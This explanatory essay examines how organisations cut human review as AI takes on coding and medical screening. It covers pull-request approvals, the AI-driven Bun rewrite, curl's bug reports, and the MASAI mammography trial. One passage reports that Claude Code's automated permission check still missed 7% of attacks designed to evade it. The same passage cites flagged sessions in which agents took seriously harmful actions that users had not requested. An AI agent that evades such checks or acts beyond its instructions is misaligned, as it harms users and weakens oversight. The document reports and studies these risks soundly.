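Software companies can change how they review work without waiting for a new law, and several have done so as AI took over much of the coding. On most teams, a programmer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the lines she wants to add or remove. In *code review*, a colleague reads the request, comments on it, and approves it or asks for changes. After approval, the programmer can *merge* the change, making it part of the product.

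### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers submitted between January 2024 and April 2026.

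By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-authored. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after she started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Developers chose when to start, so simply comparing users with non-users would mislead. If a developer's output rose 30% while her colleagues' rose 10%, the comparison would attribute only the difference to AI. The study estimated that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more, to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

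Two stricter methods give an average effect of only 14 to 18%, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Whatever the cause, the company's reviewers had to handle the extra requests.

### Twice the load per reviewer

The company's number of requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The requests were also longer, and a rough calculation from their average size suggests that each reviewer faced about 2.4 times as many changed lines.

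The table converts the percentages that He and colleagues report into approximate numbers, starting from 100 requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more requests than before, but the extra reviewers account for roughly all of the increase. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fixed capacity for thorough review, and most of the extra requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

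A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully. She may have found nothing wrong, and by 2026 an AI tool had often already made the obvious comments. But reviewers with twice as many requests, most of them longer, probably didn't read them all as closely as before.

AI-authored requests that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments.

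Delays across the whole company rose through 2025. They fell in 2026 because more requests were merged without a human comment, not because reviewers had caught up. Among requests that did get a human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific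 contributors probably account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Approval came fastest for contributors with little previous involvement in the code, even though one would expect their work to need the most checking.

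### Does a flat revert rate show that quality held?

A team can *revert* a merged change that causes trouble, which restores the old code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased. The share of requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

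The merge rate is nearly useless for this purpose because it records the decisions of the same reviewers whose attention is in doubt. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after a change has gone into use. But reverts fell as a share of all requests partly because the total grew. Per developer, He and colleagues estimate that reverts rose 1.4 times while all requests rose 1.8 times. A customer affected by every bad change would therefore have noticed more of them, even though the share fell.

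Teams also revert only the faults they notice, and when AI can write a fix in minutes, many will fix a fault instead of reverting it. Bug-fix requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than any other kind. Some of these may have fixed old bugs that nobody had had time for, which would be a benefit of AI. Others may have fixed new AI-written code, and the company's data can't separate the two.

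He and colleagues looked for signs of such repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-authored request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so they may have been busier. The test misses bugs that a colleague repaired and bugs that took more than two weeks to appear.

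The share of AI-authored requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so most of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months. People would notice a broken checkout page in that time, but they often need longer to discover a security hole or a design that makes every later change harder.

Perhaps human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so losing some of it did little harm. He and colleagues cite a paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. But review also teaches colleagues how the product works, and revert counts don't measure that. If nobody reads a third of the changes, fewer people will be able to repair the code or judge the AI's next proposal. He and colleagues mention the danger that relying on AI erodes the skill of checking it, but they cite a conceptual framework for this rather than a measurement.

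The company could learn more by having experienced engineers thoroughly examine 100 silently approved requests from 2024 and 100 from 2026. It could then compare the number of serious faults in each group.

### A million lines in eleven days

The company's reviewers still read some of the code. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner took on a project where reading most of the code was not feasible. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025.

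In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Mistakes in handling memory had caused crashes and leaks in Bun, and Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that the project, which took 11 days with Claude, would have taken a small team a year.

The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. The Rust version is longer, and the pull request added more than a million lines, which would take her at least 2,500 hours. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute produced more than three hours of reading. If Sumner had read at the same rate for eight hours a day, he would have read about 35,000 lines in the 11 days, or some 3% of the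 added lines.

Sumner put his effort into the process instead. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read the resulting guide himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two other copies checked each piece of code. These reviewers saw only the change and were told to find what was wrong with it. Sumner monitored the output, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

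According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies finished a first version in about two days, but none of it compiled. Fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, and much of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests.

These tests were the main substitute for human reading. Bun's test suite makes about a million checks of the program's behavior, such as whether a function returns the right value. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on both the old and new programs. This method suits translation unusually well because the old program defines the right answer. Someone who asks AI for a new product has no such standard to test it against.

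Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so a faithful translation will keep any fault in the old program that no test covered. Passing tests are also weak evidence that a person can understand the code, although Sumner reduced this problem by keeping the original structure, which his team already knew.

Faults that depend on timing are especially hard to catch. The AI reviewers found one case in which the new code scheduled another piece of software to close a connection later, but released the memory for that connection immediately. The other software would then have used memory that had already been released. The compiler had accepted this code, and such a fault can stay hidden through many test runs before it causes a crash.

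Sumner is frank about the difficulties, but he works for Anthropic and was using a pre-release version of its model. The best outside evidence that the translation works is that it is widely used. The programmer Simon Willison found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concludes that it is running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Users would probably have noticed serious everyday failures by now, but a rare security flaw might still be undiscovered.

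### Approving what a coding agent does

Besides reviewing finished code, people supervise coding agents at work. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, which is a clearer sign that people found them a nuisance.

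Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Researchers recorded whether the tester approved the command and whether Anthropic's automated check would have blocked it.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
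|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the automated check alone, and the human check would have meant dozens or hundreds of interruptions a day.

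The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a developer working on her company's database might look more carefully. But Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the approval mode and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

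On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the check with attacks designed to get past it, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to systems that customers depend on.

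Users were much more demanding about plans than about single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. Some of them had probably changed their minds about what they wanted rather than found a fault. Still, the figure is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, in which questions about an AI's plan made people rely on it less blindly. A developer who no longer has to approve hundreds of commands has more attention left for the plan.

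She will also have more finished code to review. Anthropic reports that business users of automated approval ship about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest developers may have switched first. Some of its customers have agents work overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. Automating approval can therefore add to the work of code review.

### curl stops paying for bug reports

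The maintainers of curl, a free tool that transfers data over the internet, instead tried to reduce the number of submissions they received. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices.

From 2019 the project rewarded people who reported security flaws. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg credits the scheme with 87 confirmed flaws, for just over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. In 2025, when many AI-written reports arrived, fewer than 5% did, so the team had to read more than twenty reports to find one flaw, up from six or seven.

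The project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He decided not to charge people to submit reports because international payments and refunds would create work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

Reports fell at first. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg (2026) did not claim success, because the project had also moved its reports to another website. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that this move was a mistake, and the project returned to the old website on 1 March, still without rewards. By 11 April, Stenberg put the reporting rate at a little over double that of 2025.

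These new reports were much better. People were using AI to find genuine problems. Ending the rewards had removed a reason to submit rubbish, but many people evidently didn't need payment to send in useful reports. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, wrote that he might soon have to cut his hours.

In July, curl's maintainers accepted no security reports. Stenberg (2026) says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on neglected parts of curl, and as far as he knows, no paying customer was worse off. He can't say whether attackers found any flaws in the meantime, but he would be surprised if they had.

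On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using an AI scanner, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's device. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had been ready on 1 July, it would have waited a month.

Refusing reports means missing more security flaws as the reports improve. When fewer than 5% of reports were real, turning away 100 meant missing fewer than five flaws. Stenberg (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes a batch of 45 findings from an AI scanner, of which five were security flaws and 36 were ordinary bugs. Security flaws made up 11% of the batch, which he says was below the year's average. At that average, turning away 100 reports would now mean missing more than 11 flaws.

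The project has since stopped trying to keep reports out and is looking for more people to handle them. From 26 October 2026, according to daniel.haxx.se, people must report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, and will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws because he sees no other way to cope.

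### Amazon and the senior engineers

In March 2026 Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not buy anything or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any AI-assisted change.

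Amazon disputes much of this. Tech Brew (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied the account of a new review process. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's claim that only one incident involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information, not because AI-written code was faulty. It is therefore uncertain whether Amazon restored human approval, and nobody has published error rates from before and after the reported change.

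If Amazon's explanation is right, the reported rule would have done little to prevent that incident, because a senior engineer who reads the code may not check the information behind a colleague's decision. If AI-written code caused the incident, the rule could help, but only with enough senior engineers. Suppose eight junior engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. One senior engineer would need eight hours a day to review them all. If her employer also expects her to do her own work, she will probably give silent approvals, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. For her to review every change properly, the employer has to limit the juniors' submissions to what she has time to read.

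### What each choice cost

| Choice | Known cost | Cost nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviews most pull requests | People don't read about a third of changes | Faults that surface later, and colleagues who no longer know the code |
| Tests and AI reviewers replace reading (Bun) | Hardly anyone has read the new code | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Automated approval of an agent's actions | 11% of dangerous commands pass in the experiment | Time people need to review the extra code |
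| curl ends rewards | The relief lasted about two months | Flaws that researchers kept to themselves or sold |
| curl refuses reports for a month | Reports wait for up to a month | Attacks in the meantime |
| Senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes | Eight hours a day in the example | Whether the number of failures fell |

The case for automated approval is strongest because someone compared it with the human check it replaced and found that the human check had barely worked. Nobody has made that comparison for code review, so the company that He and colleagues studied can't tell how much protection it gave up.

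How much that matters depends on whether a team can undo a mistake. The company runs its software on its own systems, so it can withdraw a bad change for all its customers at once. Stenberg can publish a fix, but he can't install it in the cars that run his code. The company can therefore let a machine approve a new button, but a person should still read any change that deletes customers' data or exposes it to strangers, because reverting the code wouldn't undo the harm.

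## Breast screening with fewer human readings

Breast screening offers one of the most careful tests of what happens when people check less, although a missed tumour is harder to correct than a faulty line of code. Researchers in Sweden removed nearly half of the human readings for one group of women, then followed the women for two years to find cancers the radiologists had missed.

### Why two radiologists read each scan

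Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays), mostly of women without symptoms. Fewer than 1 in 100 has cancer. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

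A second reading of each mammogram finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis that found a gain of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. At 50 readings an hour, the speed they assume, finding one extra cancer takes about 45 hours of a radiologist's time. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and two readers still miss signs of cancer. In about 20 to 30% of cancers that develop between screenings, the woman's previous mammogram already showed highly suspicious signs.

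### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned them to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total.

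Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, but the researchers told radiologists to read the mammogram before turning on the marks, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers also told radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with counts of later cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

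| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be about 970 hours.

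The last row shows the main outcome, *interval cancers*, which include both tumours that radiologists missed and tumours that grew after the screening. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if it led to at most 20% more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is just under the 20% limit, the procedure narrowly passed.

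Lund University announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant. Both overstate the result, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

The benefit of finding 76 extra cancers at screening is also uncertain. If most of them would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Many were probably tumours that the next screening would have found, or that would never have harmed the woman. Early detection can save a woman's life, but it harms her if it leads to treatment for a harmless tumour.

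The types of cancer found give mixed evidence. Radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. They found no more of the least aggressive cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 found using AI compared with 67 in the other group. Results from the next screening round would help, because large or advanced tumours should then be rarer among women whose cancers the AI helped to find early.

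The trial removed one human reading and gave the remaining radiologist AI support at the same time, so it doesn't show that second readings are useless. Two radiologists with AI might have found even more cancers.

### Why the researchers could measure the harm

Cancers missed in breast screening are usually found eventually, unlike the errors missed in most reviewers' work. The researchers could look for missed cancers in the regional cancer registry, and laboratory examination of tissue showed whether a recalled woman had cancer.

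Random assignment ruled out the kind of rival explanation that remains possible in the Polish colonoscopy study, because both groups went through the same clinics in the same months. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, but they rolled a die before each session to choose the group. Only 172 women opted out.

The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare, at fewer than 2 per 1,000 women. It also had to be long, because anyone judging it after three months would have known about the readings saved and the cancers found, but very little about the cancers missed.

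The trial also had safeguards. A radiologist still examined every mammogram and made the final decision on recall. The researchers monitored the overall recall rate throughout, because a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. They also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if screening with AI had found only 3 cancers per 1,000, but it found 6.1. This analysis was a fairly weak safeguard because 40,000 women had already been screened with AI by then. Still, an employer who lets AI approve most of her company's code often has no stopping rule.

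### When radiologists follow wrong suggestions

Experiments with planted errors are much less reassuring. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. RSNA (2023), the radiological society whose journal published the study, reported that radiologists at every level of expertise were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

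| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the 40 AI suggestions in the experiment were wrong. A clinic would be unlikely to keep a product that failed so often, and no patient's health depended on the radiologists' ratings. The experiment indicates how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist, but the effect on a real screening programme also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

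AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in a newer eye-tracking experiment, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) apparently describes the same experiment, by Taib and colleagues, and adds that false alarms did little harm. That makes sense, because a radiologist can examine the spot a false alarm marks and reject it, but has no such prompt to look when the AI misses a cancer.

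False alarms from AI can also mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as normal, down from 19 without AI. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the AI's marks.

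Trainees may also follow the AI after reaching the right conclusion themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, found that radiology residents who had classified a mammogram correctly still followed a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases when deciding what to do next. In another study of residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some became more confident without changing their rating, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A supervisor would be wrong to take that added confidence as a sign that they had looked again.

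### How both results can be true

An AI can improve a radiologist's overall results while making her worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and a radiologist working alone would find 70 of the tumours. An AI marks 80 of the 100. With its help she finds 80 tumours in total: 72 of the 80 it marks, but only 8 of the 20 it misses, because the absence of a mark reassures her.

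| | Tumours | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the tumour | 80 | 56 | 72 |
| AI misses the tumour | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

She finds 10 more tumours in total but 6 fewer of the ones only she could have found. These numbers are invented, though the drop from 70% to 40% resembles the eye-tracking result.

Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the AI marks only half the tumours on its images. Out of 100 tumours, the radiologist finds 45 of the 50 that the AI marks and 20 of the 50 that it misses. That makes 65, fewer than she would find alone. She has come to rely on the AI by the time it gets worse, which is when patients most need her independent judgement.

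A trial by the developers of an AI for lung pathology shows the same pattern in real data. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these cases, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. But in 477 cases, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it.

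Of the 93 matching errors, 81 were cases that the pathologist had also got wrong without AI, and only 12 changed from right to wrong. The 78% rate of agreement therefore probably came mostly from cases that were hard for both, not from blind agreement. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias but less so about safety, because a human check adds little protection if people and machines fail on the same cases.

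MASAI's radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the AI had placed in the highest risk category, so they clearly didn't accept every alarm. Lång and colleagues concluded from the steady false-positive rate that the AI had caused no harmful automation bias. But false positives show only whether radiologists accept too many alarms. The newer experiment suggests that the greater danger is radiologists missing cancers the AI doesn't flag, and interval cancers are better evidence of that. They show that the whole procedure did about as well as double reading or better, but not how carefully anyone read the scans with low scores.

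Other designs protect independence by hiding the AI's result from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the ScreenTrustCAD trial did this. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that replacing the second radiologist with AI in that trial kept cancer detection about the same but led to 38% more disputed cases for people to settle. Settling the extra disputes that come with independent reading takes up some of the time the AI saves.

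### Would it work elsewhere, or for longer?

Sweden may have been an easy place to drop a reading. The second reader there already knew the first reader's verdict, so the two readings were not fully independent. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read independently, so dropping one reading could do more harm. Skåne's radiologists also recall only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards, and most of the radiologists in the trial had long experience.

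The results apply to one version of one product. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a later one. The later version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which screening had missed. MASAI's researchers are keeping their mammograms to test new versions on, but these tests can't show how radiologists will respond to a new AI.

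Enrolment lasted only 20 months, which is too short to show how years of AI-sorted work affect a radiologist's skill. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance later. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI more. Chance could also explain the rise. If growing trust was the reason, it helped during the trial but could make radiologists less careful afterward.

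Some programmes will want to drop the remaining reading for low-risk scans. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7. They recalled 259 of these women, and 6 had cancer. Without these readings, the programme would have cut its remaining workload by about two-thirds and avoided up to 253 false alarms, but missed 6 of the 244 cancers it found. These readings found about one cancer per 5,000, less than half the yield of an ordinary second reading.

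But 6 may be too low an estimate of what a radiologist could find. She knew these scans had low scores, and if that made her look less carefully, she would have missed some cancers she could otherwise have seen. A programme could test this by hiding the scores on a random sample of low-risk scans and comparing the results. It should do this before removing the reading, because no radiologist would read these scans afterwards.

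Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes American researchers who think radiologists can probably trust low-risk AI results, because the cancers their AI missed were few and small. They assumed women would be screened every year. With two or three years between screenings, a small missed tumour has more time to grow.

### What screening programmes decided in 2026

According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening, and more are likely to follow. England is running its own trial first. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the start of EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist can read most images instead of two, and a specialist will still see every scan.

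England has good reason not to rely on the Swedish result. It invites women for screening every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a missed cancer can go unnoticed for longer. The researchers have tested four AI systems for the English trial, which may also show whether the benefit depends on the product. The drawback of waiting is that English radiologists will keep doing second readings that may prove unnecessary.

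Swedish regions that adopt the procedure for everyone will lose their comparison group. They can still count interval cancers, but if the number changes, they won't easily know why. Keeping double reading for a small random share of women would preserve a comparison with a modest amount of extra reading.

### Could policy advice follow the same model?

A field should meet several conditions before copying MASAI. The table compares breast screening with a government ministry that uses AI to draft policy advice and wants one official to review each paper instead of two.

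| Condition | Breast screening | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually learns which items were wrong | Usually within a few years | Often never |
| Experts agree on what counts as an error | Tissue samples settle most cases | They disagree about aims as well as facts |
| There are enough similar items to compare | Over 100,000 in the trial | A few hundred varied papers a year |
| The AI can tell which items need more checking | The top 7% of scores contained 85% of the cancers found | Nobody has shown this |
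| A person still checks every item, and the test can stop early | Yes | Possible |

The ministry fails the first condition even if its officials are excellent. Suppose a paper recommends a subsidy for home insulation and energy use falls. Prices, the weather and other policies will also have changed, and nobody can observe the same country without the subsidy. If the minister rejects the advice, there is even less evidence to learn from.

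The ministry also has too few papers for such a trial. Suppose 5% of papers contain a serious error and the ministry could somehow identify them all afterwards. It would still need more than 10,000 papers to rule out a one-fifth increase in errors with reasonable confidence. At 500 papers a year, the trial would take over 20 years, and the AI would have changed many times by then.

The ministry couldn't assume that the Swedish result would apply to its own work, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Radiologists and officials both have to notice what the AI left out, but a radiologist is looking for signs of one disease in a standard picture, while an official has to notice that a well-written paper omits the option that would have worked best.

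Parts of the job do meet the conditions. Someone can look up whether a paper's figures, quotations and legal references are correct, and a ministry produces thousands of them a year. The ministry could let AI check these, have one official verify a random sample, and measure how many errors get through. Two officials could then spend the time saved judging whether the recommendation is sensible.
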